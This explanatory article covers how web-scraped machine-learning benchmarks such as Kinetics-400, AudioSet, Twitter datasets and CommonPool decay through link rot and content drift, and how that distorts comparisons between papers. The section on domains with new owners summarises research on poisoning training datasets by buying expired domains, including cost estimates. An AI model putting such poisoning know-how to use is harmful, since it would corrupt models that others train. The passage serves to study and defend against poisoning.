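# Reproducing results on benchmark datasets scraped from the web: how the data decays and what that does to comparisons between papers

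## How web-scraped benchmarks are shared, and why two copies differ

In machine learning, a benchmark is a collection of examples with known answers, plus a rule for scoring a model's answers against them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods. If one image classifier correctly names 81% of ten thousand photographs and another names 78% of the same photographs, that is evidence, though not conclusive, that the first method is better.

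Many benchmarks consist of photographs, YouTube clips or Twitter (now X) posts that somebody found on the web. The people who build such a benchmark often publish only an *address list*, a file of web addresses or item identifiers with a label for each item, and every research group has to fetch the items itself. Over time, uploaders delete videos and websites close or start blocking download programs, so a group that starts from the same list a few years later ends up with less data. Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023), in *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, checked 24 web-sourced datasets and found that over 20% of the content was already gone. Two groups can therefore name the same dataset in their papers but have trained and tested on different data.

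### What a score depends on

The makers of a dataset usually divide it into three parts, or *splits*. The model learns from the training split. Researchers use the validation split to make choices, such as how long to train or which version to keep. They use the test split last, ideally only once, to measure how well the finished model does on examples that played no part in building it. The separation matters because making choices with the validation split also fits the model to that split. If you try fifty versions and keep the one with the best validation score, you've kept it partly because it's good and partly because it got lucky on those examples, so its score will tend to be a little too high.

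Accuracy, the simplest score, is the number of items the model gets right divided by the number of items in the split. A model with 75.0% accuracy on 20,000 clips got 15,000 of them right. Some clips are easy and some are nearly impossible, so removing a couple of thousand can change the same model's accuracy. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which items it covers.

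The running example here is the dataset now called Kinetics-400. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay et al., 2017) introduced it as a collection of 306,245 YouTube clips, each about ten seconds long and labeled with one of 400 human actions, such as riding a bike or playing violin. Paid workers watched the candidate clips, and at least three had to confirm that the action took place. The validation split had 50 clips per action (20,000 in total) and the test split had 100 (40,000 in total). For variety, the team took every clip from a different video, whereas the older UCF-101 dataset included seven clips from a single video of the same person brushing their hair. Each Kinetics clip therefore depends on its own YouTube page staying up.

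The Kinetics team withheld the labels of the test clips for use in a competition. *Learning Spatio-Temporal Representation with Local and Global Diffusion* (2019) notes that the labels were still not public two years later and that performance on Kinetics-400 is "all reported on the validation set". In practice, the 20,000 validation clips serve as the test set, which is why losses among them matter so much.

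### Why the makers publish addresses

Copyright is the most obvious reason to share a list of image addresses, which doesn't copy the photographs themselves. Someone who puts a photograph on a website normally still owns it, and a dataset maker who republishes a million photographs is probably doing so without permission. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilds part of a large image dataset called Incidents1M, says the public release contains only labels and the original addresses because of copyright and bandwidth.

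Platforms add rules of their own. AudioSet is Google's collection of ten-second YouTube segments with labels for the sounds in them. When Deng (2017), in *How to download easily the audio files instead of the provided features?*, asked the AudioSet mailing list for the audio itself, Jort Gemmeke of the AudioSet team replied within the hour that the team didn't support this, because YouTube's terms of service forbid it. (Google owns YouTube, so even common ownership didn't help.)

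Twitter's rule on sharing is the most explicit. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, quotes the company's developer policy of the time, under which anyone who passes Twitter content to third parties "will only distribute or allow download of Tweet IDs and/or User IDs". A tweet ID is a number. Whoever receives it can send it to Twitter's API, the interface through which programs request data, and get back the text and the author's details if the tweet still exists. This is called "rehydrating". The policy also allowed people to share up to 50,000 full tweets per user per day, as long as the export wasn't automated. That helps with a small dataset but is not much use for one like Zubiaga's, which covers 30 news events and contains over 147 million tweets.

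Twitter's rules on sharing tweets have changed over the years. *Tracing the Erratic Evolution of Twitter's Terms of Service for API Access* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Oliver Watteler and Jan Schwalbach, who recovered the old terms from the Internet Archive. The earliest terms were very permissive, those of 2010 required written approval for any sharing, and from 2014 researchers could share IDs. As of April 2026, X's *Developer Policy* still restricts sharing to IDs and caps how many one recipient may get in 30 days, though academic researchers have separate terms. For full posts, the policy allows 500 per person per day, but X's *Restricted use cases* page allows 50,000. Under either limit, a large benchmark has to be shared as IDs.

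Two further problems make the Twitter case harder than the YouTube one. First, X requires anyone who stores posts to delete or change them when the originals disappear or change on the platform. This applies even to the group that collected the data, so a group that follows the rule can't keep its full original copy either. Second, rehydrating became expensive. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company dismantled its academic access programme in 2023 and set the price of enterprise access at $42,000 a month. For a group that needs millions of posts and doesn't have that kind of money, the ID list is practically useless.

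Size is another reason to share a list of addresses instead of the files themselves. The videos of Kinetics-600, a 2018 edition with 600 actions, take up 779 GB according to Voxel51's *Kinetics 600*, while the zipped address list for the training split of Kinetics-400 is 9.2 MB. Anyone who distributes the videos has to pay to host and send them. With an address list, the original hosts pay instead, and *Public Domain 12M* (2024) points out that for images these are often public institutions.

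### From a row to a training example

git-disl's *Kinetics*, a page that reproduces the dataset's release notes, describes the columns of the list. The row below uses them for a real clip, which also turns up in Hugging Face's *streaming gebd causal*, a later dataset that reuses Kinetics videos. (The actual list has one more column, for whether the video has a Creative Commons licence.)

| label | youtube_id | time_start | time_end | split |
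|---|---|---|---|---|
| air drumming | tdpHu69TU5w | 4 | 14 | train |

To turn this into something a model can learn from, a group has to:

1. Add the identifier to YouTube's standard address and download the video.
2. Cut out seconds 4 to 14.
3. Save the result under a name that identifies the clip. The Kinetics loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, joins the identifier to the two times and pads each time with zeros, which gives `tdpHu69TU5w_000004_000014.mp4`.
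4. Put the file in a folder called `air_drumming`. From here on, the folder name is the label.
5. During training, open the file, pick out some frames, shrink them to a standard size and pass them to the model along with the label.

Groups can end up with slightly different copies. For example, some videos end before the stated end time, according to the release notes, and each group has to decide what to do with a clip that's too short.

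A worse kind of error makes an available video look deleted. AudioSet's rows have the same form as those of Kinetics, and the example on Google's *Download* page is video `-0RWZT-miFs`, whose identifier begins with a hyphen, seconds 420 to 430, with codes for "Keys jangling" and "Car". In June 2017 a user in the thread that Deng had started complained that 5 to 10% of the videos were unavailable, and gave line 53 of the evaluation list as an example. Dan Ellis of the AudioSet team found that the video was still there and that the user had dropped the hyphen from its identifier. The list is sorted, and hyphens sort before letters, so the identifiers in the first few hundred rows all begin with one. A download script with this bug would lose all of those videos, and its author would naturally assume they were gone from YouTube.

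### Link rot, content drift and snapshots

In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) distinguish link rot, where a web address stops working, from content drift, where the content at that address changes. They studied links in scientific papers, but the terms also apply to datasets.

*Link rot* means that an address stops returning the item it once pointed to, for example because the uploader deleted the air-drumming video. It affects address lists as it does the rest of the web. A Pew Research Center study, cited in the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), found that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later.

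*Content drift* means that an address still works but returns something different. For example, Jones and colleagues show that the text and layout of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory's home page changed dramatically between May and August 2009. Drift is worse than a dead link because it doesn't produce an error, as a dead link usually does. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines a common version of this, in which the server returns code 200, which signals success, with an error notice or a placeholder page. Tweets drift in a milder way. The text may be the same, but as Zubiaga notes, the author's follower count will have changed since the original collection, which is a problem for any model that uses follower counts.

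A *snapshot* is the set of items that one group actually obtained on a given date, and *retention* is the share of the original items still available. The year on a paper isn't a reliable guide to the snapshot behind it, as counts of the Kinetics-400 validation split show. *MoViNets* (2021) reports 17,686 clips available on 20 September 2020, a retention of 88.4%. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports 18,059 on 14 October 2020, 373 more clips three and a half weeks later. Deleted videos rarely come back, so the difference probably lies in how the two teams fetched or counted them (some videos play in one country and not in another, for example). *VLG* (2022), more than two years after those counts, describes a copy with 19,796 validation clips, which most likely dates from an earlier download or comes from someone who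 had made one. These are all old numbers, and a fresh download today would probably yield fewer clips.

Two copies of the same size can also contain different images. *Theia* used exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, and its download program replaced every image it couldn't get with the next one on the list. Running the same program a year later would again produce exactly 100,000 images, but some of them would be different.

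Competition organisers have long known about this. According to git-disl, the contest that used Kinetics-400 scored entrants only on the videos still available after the submission deadline, and Zubiaga describes the same practice in contests on Twitter data. This is a rough form of scoring on the *shared subset*, the items present in every snapshot being compared. It makes scores comparable within one contest, but not with those in papers from before or after it.

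### Datasets that come as files

The alternative is to distribute the items themselves. AudioSet does a bit of both. Google offers the address list and a 2.4 GB file of audio features, 128 numbers for each second of sound. It also provides a *checksum*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Two groups whose copies of the features produce the same checksum have the same data, whatever has since happened to the videos on YouTube. But the features come from a single 2017 model and can't be turned back into sound, so a researcher who wants to try a new way of processing the audio has to go back to the address list.

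Public Domain 12M, an image collection, stores its images under the control of its maintainers. According to *Public Domain 12M*, this is possible only because the maintainers understand the images to be in the public domain. The dataset can still change. When an image has to be removed, the maintainers replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. They make each replacement once, in the central copy, whereas with a list of addresses, each group's copy loses images separately.

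Kinetics is now available as files too. Voxel51 reports that the Common Visual Data Foundation (CVDF) hosts the videos because so many had become unavailable on YouTube. The hosted training split of Kinetics-600 has 427,549 videos, but the official one had 392,622 at release, so the hosted copy can't simply be the original list with the missing videos restored. When a paper gives only the name Kinetics-600, readers can't tell whether the group used the hosted copy, the official list, or a private download made years ago. The group can remove the doubt by publishing a *manifest*, a file listing exactly which items it used, ideally with a checksum for each.

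### A 75% and a 74%

Suppose a group publishes an accuracy of 75.0% on the 20,000 validation clips of Kinetics-400. Later, a second group tries to reproduce the result, following the paper's method as closely as it can. It uses the address list to download the data but can obtain only 18,059 of the validation clips, the number that Smaira and colleagues found in October 2020. It trains the model, tests it on those clips and gets 74%.

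The second group's test set is missing 1,941 clips that the first group's model had to classify, and that model's answers on them, right or wrong, are part of the 75.0%. The second group's training data have probably shrunk too, since by the same count only 220,033 of the original 246,245 training clips were left. The paper it is trying to reproduce gives one number for the whole validation split and doesn't list which clips the model got right, so the second group can't recompute the first group's score on the clips that remain. A different score therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the second group had failed to reproduce the result.

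## Counting what is missing and estimating how fast a dataset decays

The second group in that example knows it lacks 1,941 clips only because the makers of Kinetics published the size of the original split. Every reproduction on such a dataset should begin by comparing the number of items in each split at release with the number the group can obtain today. These two numbers give the retention, and both are harder to determine than they seem.

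### The count at release

The original count should come from the people who made the dataset, because later papers round it. For the Kinetics-400 training split, Smaira and colleagues give 246,245 clips, while *Learning Video Representations from Textual Web Supervision* (Stroud, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives 247K. The same 225,000 surviving clips are 91.4% of the exact figure and 91.1% of the rounded one. That 0.3-point difference hardly matters here, but it would in a dataset that had lost only 1%.

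New editions cause worse confusion. By October 2020, Kinetics-700 had lost almost 13,000 of its 545,317 training clips. Smaira and colleagues then collected new clips for the 123 rarest of its 700 actions until each had at least 700. The new edition, Kinetics-700-2020, has 545,793 training clips, so the two editions differ in size by less than 0.1%, even though at least 13,423 clips in the newer one did not survive from the older one. Someone who finds about 545,000 files in an old folder can't tell from the count which edition it is, and might conclude that Kinetics-700 never lost any clips.

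### Retention per split and per class

Missing items need to be counted separately for each split, because the splits serve different purposes and don't always shrink at the same rate. The percentages below are calculated from Smaira and colleagues' published counts for each split as of 14 October 2020.

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 220,033 of 246,245 (89.4%) | 18,059 of 20,000 (90.3%) | 35,400 of 40,000 (88.5%) |
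| Kinetics-600 | 371,910 of 392,622 (94.7%) | 28,366 of 30,000 (94.6%) | 56,703 of 60,000 (94.5%) |
| Kinetics-700 | 532,370 of 545,317 (97.6%) | 34,056 of 35,000 (97.3%) | 67,302 of 70,000 (96.1%) |

In Kinetics-600, the three splits have kept nearly the same share of their clips. In Kinetics-400, the test split kept 1.8 percentage points less than the validation split, which is far too large a gap to be chance with tens of thousands of clips in each. The cause is unclear, but a group can't measure the training split and assume the same figure for the clips it tests on.

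Retention per class matters too, because an average can hide a few actions that have lost a lot. In October 2020 Kinetics-400 had 683 clips per action on average over all three splits, but the rarest action had only 303. The original 2017 paper promised at least 400 clips for every action. That action had therefore lost at least 97 clips, or about a quarter of its total if it started from the minimum, whereas the dataset as a whole had lost 11%. (Whether such gaps follow a pattern needs a test of its own.)

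A recent paper shows how to report all this. *CineMME* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding published in November, relies on 975 YouTube videos. In July its makers requested the metadata of every one of them, and YouTube returned it for 925, or 94.9%. But the items that the benchmark scores are mostly questions about the videos, and one video can carry many questions or few. The makers therefore also counted what would remain in each part of the benchmark without the 50 missing videos:

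| Part of the benchmark | Remaining | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,575 of 1,600 | 98.4% |
| Open-ended questions | 302 of 316 | 95.6% |
| Videos for the "grounding" tasks | 513 of 546 | 94.0% |

They also break the questions down by category. The multiple-choice category on social matters lost 2 of its 419 questions, and the open-ended category on narrative lost 3 of 48, or over 6%. Losing three questions could be chance, but in a category that small each lost question moves the score by about two points.

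The paper also explains that a video returning metadata still exists on YouTube, but a particular group may not be able to download it, since that can depend on the country and on whether the user has logged in. So 94.9% is more like an upper limit on the share of videos another group could download.

### Four counts of one training split

Three teams counted the training clips of Kinetics-400 in 2020. Together with the size at release, that makes four numbers:

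| Date | Source | Clips | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 (release) | Smaira and colleagues | 246,245 | 100% |
| February 2020 | Stroud and colleagues | about 225,000 | 91% |
| 20 September 2020 | *MoViNets* | 215,435 | 87.5% |
| 14 October 2020 | Smaira and colleagues | 220,033 | 89.4% |

The counts are now out of date, but they are useful because the three teams took them within nine months of each other and because the October count is 4,598 clips higher than the September one.

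The same oddity appears in the validation split and in the other editions. In October, Smaira and colleagues found 7,605 more training clips of Kinetics-600 than the MoViNets team had found in September, and 7,775 more of Kinetics-700. As a share of the original size, the gap is 1.9 percentage points for both Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-600, and 1.4 for Kinetics-700. Deleted videos are unlikely to have come back at such similar rates in three datasets, so the gap is further evidence that the two teams fetched or counted the clips differently. Both teams belonged to the same corporate group as YouTube, so outside groups can expect at least as much trouble.

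A two-point difference is about half of what Kinetics loses in a year. Measured from the February count, the training split lost 4.3% in seven months according to the September count, but only 2.2% in eight months according to the October count. Measuring how fast a dataset is shrinking requires running the same program from the same place on both dates. A published count should include at least the date, the country, the download software, the number of retries, and the rule for calling an item missing.

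### Larger lists

That last rule matters more when the items are hosted on thousands of different websites. In *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein checked over 270 million addresses from 24 datasets. The paper's footnotes list 86 status codes other than 200 that the web servers returned, some of which have no generally accepted meaning.

Anyone counting missing items has to decide how to treat each HTTP status code. Codes 404 and 410 mean that the item isn't there. Code 403 means that the server refuses access, perhaps only to download programs. Code 429 means that the program has sent too many requests, and 503 that the server is temporarily unavailable, so a later attempt may succeed. A group that counts everything except 200 as a loss will report lower retention than one that waits and tries again, as the program behind *Theia* does. A group that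 simply counts the files in its folder may overstate retention by including error pages that servers sent with code 200.

The overall result, that over 20% of the content had gone, is a single figure for 24 very different collections. If it is a share of all the addresses pooled together, the largest lists dominate it. Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein also looked for a trend with age, but they had no release dates for individual addresses and describe the analysis as crude. None of their correlations came near statistical significance. So the 20% figure isn't enough to estimate how much of a particular dataset is left or how fast it is disappearing.

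A newer count covers CommonPool, DataComp's collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, which comes in four sizes. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) could download 77% of the images in each of two pools, the small (9.8 million of 12.8 million) and the medium (98.3 million of 128 million).

The small pool is a subset of the medium one, and it gave the same answer with a tenth of the work. A much smaller sample would have done nearly as well. If a group checks *n* addresses chosen at random and finds a retention of *R*, the standard error of that figure is

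√( *R* × (1 − *R*) / *n* )

With 2,000 addresses and a retention of 0.77, this comes to 0.0094, so the true figure is very probably within two percentage points of 77%. The sample has to be random. Taking the first 2,000 rows of a list won't work, because many lists, including AudioSet's, are sorted. Sampling only estimates how much is left, so a group still has to check every item to write a manifest.

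*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that approximately 10% of the links were dead in LAION-5B, a list of about five billion image addresses that appeared in 2022. The paper studies how to tell whether a given picture was in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It mentions the dead links in an appendix on limitations and doesn't describe a systematic count, so its figure is weaker evidence than the CommonPool figures.

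### A constant rate of loss

It's often useful to turn a count into a rate, for instance to guess whether a download is still worth attempting. The simplest model assumes that every item has the same chance of vanishing in any given year, however long it has been online. The dataset then loses the same share of what remains each year, and the retention after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = exp(−*r* × *t*)

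where *r* is the rate of loss per year. When *r* is small, it is nearly the same as the share lost each year: a rate of 0.04 means that 3.9% of the remaining items disappear annually. Turning the formula around gives the rate from a single count:

*r* = −ln(*R*) / *t*

The Kinetics-400 training split still had 87.5% of its clips on 20 September 2020, about 3.3 years after its release. The natural logarithm of 0.875 is −0.134, and dividing 0.134 by 3.3 gives a loss rate of 0.040, or about 4% a year. *MoViNets* also reports that each Kinetics dataset loses about 4% of its examples per year. At that rate, half of the clips would be gone after about 17 years.

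The October count gives a slower rate. Kinetics-400 had 89.4% of its clips left after 3.4 years, a loss of 3.3% a year. The same team's counts imply losses of 2.5% a year for Kinetics-600 and 1.9% for Kinetics-700, while the MoViNets counts give 4.0%, 3.6% and 3.2% for the three datasets. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the counting gap described above, which affects the youngest dataset most. After little more than a year, Kinetics-700 had lost 3.8% of its training clips by the MoViNets count and 2.4% by the October count. By both counts, the rate differs among the three datasets, although every clip comes from YouTube.

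Late 2026 is about 9.6 years after the release of Kinetics-400. At a loss of 4% a year, about 68% of the clips would be left, or some 168,000 training clips and 13,600 validation clips. At 3.3% a year, about 73% would be left, including 14,600 validation clips. Both estimates extrapolate from a little over three years of evidence to almost ten, so they should not be cited as counts.

There seems to be no published count of Kinetics-400 on YouTube from 2025 or 2026 to check them against. One likely reason is that researchers no longer need YouTube to get the dataset. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for systems that turn videos into numerical representations, takes its Kinetics clips from the copy hosted by the Common Visual Data Foundation. Even from that copy, it didn't get a full set. *MVEB* took up to about 16 test clips for each of the 600 actions in Kinetics-600, which would make 9,600, but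 ended up with about 9,576, probably because it dropped clips when it couldn't extract the sound.

*CineMME* provides the closest to a current YouTube figure, with 5% of the videos missing four months before the paper appeared. Converting that into a decay rate would require the date on which the team first collected the videos, and comparing the rate with one for Kinetics would still mean comparing two quite different kinds of video.

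By the formula, the large image lists decay about three times as fast as Kinetics-400. CommonPool came out in 2023, so if its 77% availability was measured a little over two years later, it lost about 12% a year. LAION-5B lost 10% in roughly one year.

### Where the model fails

The rate at which items disappear depends on their age, and tweets show this most clearly. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, collected every tweet posted within a particular second. They repeated this every hour for a day, getting about 4,500 tweets each time, and then searched for the same tweets daily. After 24 hours 6.1% were no longer available, and after ten days 10.8%. People mostly delete tweets soon after posting them, because they've spotted a typo or thought better of it.

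For longer periods the team used archived tweet IDs spread over five years. For each point in time it drew five random samples of 100,000 IDs and asked Twitter for the tweets. After one month, 84.4% were still there. The loss then averaged about 2% a month for the first year and a half and slowed to about 0.6% a month. For tweets at least a month old, this curve fits the data very well:

share available = 0.40 × exp(−0.0017 × days) + 0.46

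The first term describes 40% of all tweets, which disappear at a steady rate. The 0.46 is the share that doesn't decline within the period studied. The two add up to 0.86 at day zero, so the curve leaves out the roughly 14% that disappear almost at once. It gives 68% of tweets remaining after one year, 48% after five and 46% after ten. A constant rate fitted to the first month would have predicted 13% after one year.

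An older collection supports the curve at longer time spans. The team had 165,267 tweets about online outrages, saved between 2011 and 2014. In March 2022 it found that 90,908 were missing, leaving 45%. Twitter's error messages gave the reason for nearly all of the missing tweets. About 73% no longer existed, and 27% belonged to people who had since made their accounts private. Private tweets can become available again if their authors change the setting.

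Other parts of the web follow the same pattern of fast early losses. When Stroud and colleagues collected 70 million YouTube clips, they excluded videos uploaded in the previous 90 days because they considered newer videos more likely to be deleted. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) estimated a half-life of nine years for a site's front page and one year for the pages beneath it. The half-life was 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and six months to three years for those from 2003 to 2021. According to the Pew Research Center, as quoted in DSHR's Blog's *Pew Research On Link Rot* (2024), a quarter of the pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were inaccessible by October 2023. By then, 8% of the pages from 2023 were gone, whereas the 38% loss among pages from 2013 is equivalent to a constant rate of less than 5% a year.

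A dataset's decay rate depends on how old its items were when they were collected. Most deletions happen soon after posting, so videos that had been online for years when they were collected are already past that period, while tweets saved within seconds of posting still have to go through it. This may partly explain why Kinetics looks so much more durable than a collection of tweets, though YouTube and Twitter differ in many other ways.

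The formula also assumes that items vanish independently, but often they don't. According to the record for *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, only 35% of 27.3 million addresses archived between 1996 and 2021 still worked in 2023, and 30% of the seven million domains no longer resolved to a server. When a domain lapses, everything on it disappears at once. In CommonPool, 50 domains account for about 45% of the English-language samples that Lee and colleagues studied. If one of the biggest hosts closed or began to block download programs, retention would drop sharply overnight, and the drop could not have been predicted from earlier counts.

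A single account can have a similar effect. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that when Twitter suspended Donald Trump, his tweets disappeared along with every retweet of them. (The company restored the account in November 2022, after a change of owner, so the retention of some datasets will have gone up.) They also warn that their curve can't account for an event such as a mass exodus of users to another platform. All their measurements date from the first half of 2022 or earlier, so the 46% floor applies to Twitter as it was then and isn't reliable for X in 2026.

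In the extreme case, a whole platform closes, as when Twitter shut down its short-video service Vine in 2017. After that, the data is available only if somebody kept copies.

Despite these limits, the formula is good enough for planning. A group can use it to predict that a fresh download of Kinetics-400 will probably yield well over half of the clips, but certainly not all of them. The formula can't replace a count or justify correcting a published score.

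### When the whole dataset is gone

Sometimes the dataset itself can no longer be found. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) traced the 270 datasets used in 517 papers on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to people. Only about 70% had a public source, and most of the others were company data that had never been public. Of the 186 datasets with a link, 154 (57% of all 270) had one that still worked and 23 had a broken one. The rest were available only on request, only as unofficial copies, or not at all because a contest had closed.

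Most of these datasets are files of ratings, clicks or purchases, so each depends on one web page staying up rather than on a separate link for every item. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of software defect datasets, explains why some had vanished: university web pages had stopped loading, hosting services had removed the files, a shortened link no longer worked, and one team had accidentally lost its data. Most of the losses happened because the hosting had ended or had never been reliable.

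An address list can disappear in the same way, and without the original identifiers nobody can calculate the retention. The list is tiny compared with the items themselves, so the first step in a reproduction is to save a copy of it, before downloading any videos.

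## Downloading the items again: changed pages, false successes and archived copies

Once the group has saved the list, its program has to find the right server for each row, send a request, follow any redirect, save the response and convert it to the format the model needs. Any of these steps can produce a wrong item without raising an error, leaving the group with a file that has the right name and folder but the wrong content for its label.

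### Domains with new owners

The holder of a domain name such as example.org rents it, usually by the year. If the holder stops paying, anyone else can rent it and control what every old address on that domain returns.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many dataset items sit on expired domains. They looked up each domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. The share of images on expired domains was higher in older datasets. It was 0.29% for LAION-2B-en, an image list from 2022; 1.04% for CC3M, a 2018 list of 3.3 million image addresses with captions; and 6.48% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought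 for less than $1,000. Collecting the images had taken nearly a year, and some of the early domains had lapsed in that time.

Someone could buy such domains and serve images that teach a model a particular mistake, which researchers call data poisoning. Controlling 0.01% of the images in any of these datasets would have cost at most $60 a year, and earlier experiments suggest that such a small share can be enough. Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that anyone had done this and found none. They did find that a domain squatter, someone who buys lapsed names in the hope of selling them on, had taken over one CC3M domain and set it up to return an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded CC3M at that point got valid image files of the advertisement, paired with the captions of the original pictures.

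"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that many people were still downloading web-scraped datasets. The study registered a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, which showed at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month. Each download created another snapshot of the dataset.

### Wrong items that arrive as successes

Even a domain that hasn't changed owners can return the wrong content. Web researchers call an error page that arrives with code 200 a "soft 404". *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* cites two older measurements of the problem. Bar-Yossef and colleagues found that about 29% of the dead links in their sample were soft 404s, and Prieto and colleagues found that 7.35% of servers return code 200 for documents that don't exist.

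Bar-Yossef and colleagues also devised a test in which the program requests a second address on the same site that almost certainly doesn't exist, such as the original address with random letters at the end. If both requests lead to the same page, that page is probably an error page. The test requires one more request per item, and it doesn't catch parked domains, where the holder shows only a placeholder, usually advertisements or an offer to sell the name.

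Redirects cause similar trouble. *SemLink* (2026), which presents a tool for checking whether a link still leads to something relevant, lists generic homepages among the typical failures. Many sites send visitors to the homepage when an article is gone, and a download program that follows the redirect will store the homepage as the article. Recording the final address as well as the requested one helps identify these false downloads, because many different articles will have ended up at the same address.

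The equivalent for photographs is a small graphic with a notice that the picture is no longer available. Checking that the file opens won't catch it, because it is a valid image. Every copy of the graphic has the same checksum, so sorting the downloaded files by checksum groups the copies. A file that appears under forty unrelated labels is almost certainly a placeholder.

Some pages contain almost nothing until a browser runs their scripts. A simple download program doesn't run scripts, so it saves a nearly empty page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* gives the example of a product page that contains only the word "Loading".

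A server can also return different content depending on where the request comes from. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, several American news sites showed European visitors a notice instead of the article. A group in Berlin and a group in Boston could run the same program on the same day and save different text for the same address.

### Saving the file

A badly written download program saves data directly under the final file name. If the connection breaks halfway through a photograph, the partial file keeps that name, and when the program restarts, it skips the item because the file already exists. If the server sends an error page, the program saves its HTML as `image.jpg`.

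The July 2026 rebuild of Incidents1M in *Theia* shows how to avoid both problems. Its program writes each image to a temporary file in 64-kilobyte pieces, and renames the file only when the whole image has arrived and passed a check. When a download fails, the program retries after increasingly long pauses before giving up. These precautions ensure that each file is a complete image, but not that it is the right one, because the squatter's advertisement would pass these checks and the address list contains nothing to compare it with.

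The rebuild's other weakness is its quota of 100,000 images, which the program fills by replacing dead links with some of the 1.7 million unused addresses. If 80% of the addresses work, the program has to try about 125,000 to fill the quota. If only 75% work a year later, it has to try about 133,000. Of the first 125,000 addresses, 93,750 would still work, so the second dataset would have 6,250 images that the first did not. Both datasets would contain 100,000 images, so a reader could not tell from the totals how many addresses had failed. A group that uses a quota should keep the list of failures and publish the addresses it ended up using.

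### Checksums, and the photographs that fail them

The strictest test of a downloaded file is to compare its checksum with one that the dataset's makers computed from the original. Carlini and colleagues had the CC3M images as downloaded in 2018, so they could run this test on a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million addresses, 2.9 million (88%) still returned an image, but only 1.1 million (33%) returned one identical to the original, and the other 1.8 million images had changed in some way.

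Most of those 1.8 million are probably still the same pictures. Websites recompress their photographs to save bandwidth, crop them, or replace them with larger versions, and each of these alters the checksum. When the team compared images by appearance instead, the squatter's domain was the only one they found with both new images and a new owner. The checksum comparison had flagged two more domains, but their owners hadn't changed. Their registrations had lapsed for a while, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

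A *perceptual hash* avoids these false alarms. It is a code computed from a picture's rough appearance, so a smaller or recompressed copy gets the same or a very similar code. COYO-700M includes these codes. They are good at catching accidental changes, but an attacker can construct an image that produces the expected code. A group with both kinds of code can accept exact matches without looking, keep images that match only in appearance but mark them as altered, and inspect a sample of the rest by eye.

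Comparing images by appearance can also overstate how many have changed. For LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images from November 2021, Carlini and colleagues had no original files, only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model called CLIP had computed from each original. They downloaded the images in April and August 2022, computed the numbers again, and counted an image as modified if the similarity was below 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted 175 million modified images in April and 183 million in August. If websites had been editing images at the pace that the April figure implies, the August figure would have been over 300 million. It is more likely that most of the 175 million were counted because the original download processed images differently from the two later ones, for example in how the programs shrank them.

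If a photograph is only smaller or more compressed, this usually matters little for naming the main object, since models shrink images anyway. Cropping is worse because it can remove the thing that the label names. Rotation can also cause trouble. *Public Domain 12M* reports that nearly 2% of photographs from Wikimedia Commons were stored with an instruction to rotate them when displayed. If a download program saves the image again and drops the instruction, the model gets a sideways picture.

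After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, among them CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish checksums of the image contents. The most popular download program for such lists, img2dataset, also gained an option to check them. LAION-5B had earlier published codes that can't detect a changed image, because they were computed from the text of the address and the caption. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig have checksums of the images, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

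Checksums are much less useful for video. YouTube keeps each video in several sizes and formats, the download program picks one, and extracting a ten-second clip usually means compressing it again. So two groups can have the same ten seconds of air drumming with different checksums. YouTube also lets uploaders trim a video without changing its address, and if someone removes a 20-second introduction, seconds 4 to 14 show something else. The practical checks are to compare the video's total length with the original length, if anybody recorded it, and to watch a random sample of the clips.

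### News articles that change

Text also changes because people keep editing it. A newspaper corrects a figure or rewrites a story as events develop, and the URL stays the same.

Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain measured this for links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019, in *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (Columbia Journalism Review). A program found that 25% of the links to specific pages were dead. Reviewers then checked 4,500 of the links the program had classified as intact, and 13% had drifted, meaning they no longer led to the information the article had referred to. For example, a 2008 article's link to a New York City Council member's page now led to the page of whoever represented the district. Among links that still worked, 4% of those from 2019 had drifted, compared with 25% of those from 2009.

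Of all the links, 75% worked, but 13% of those (about 10% of all links) no longer led to the right content. Only about 65% of the links therefore still led to the right content.

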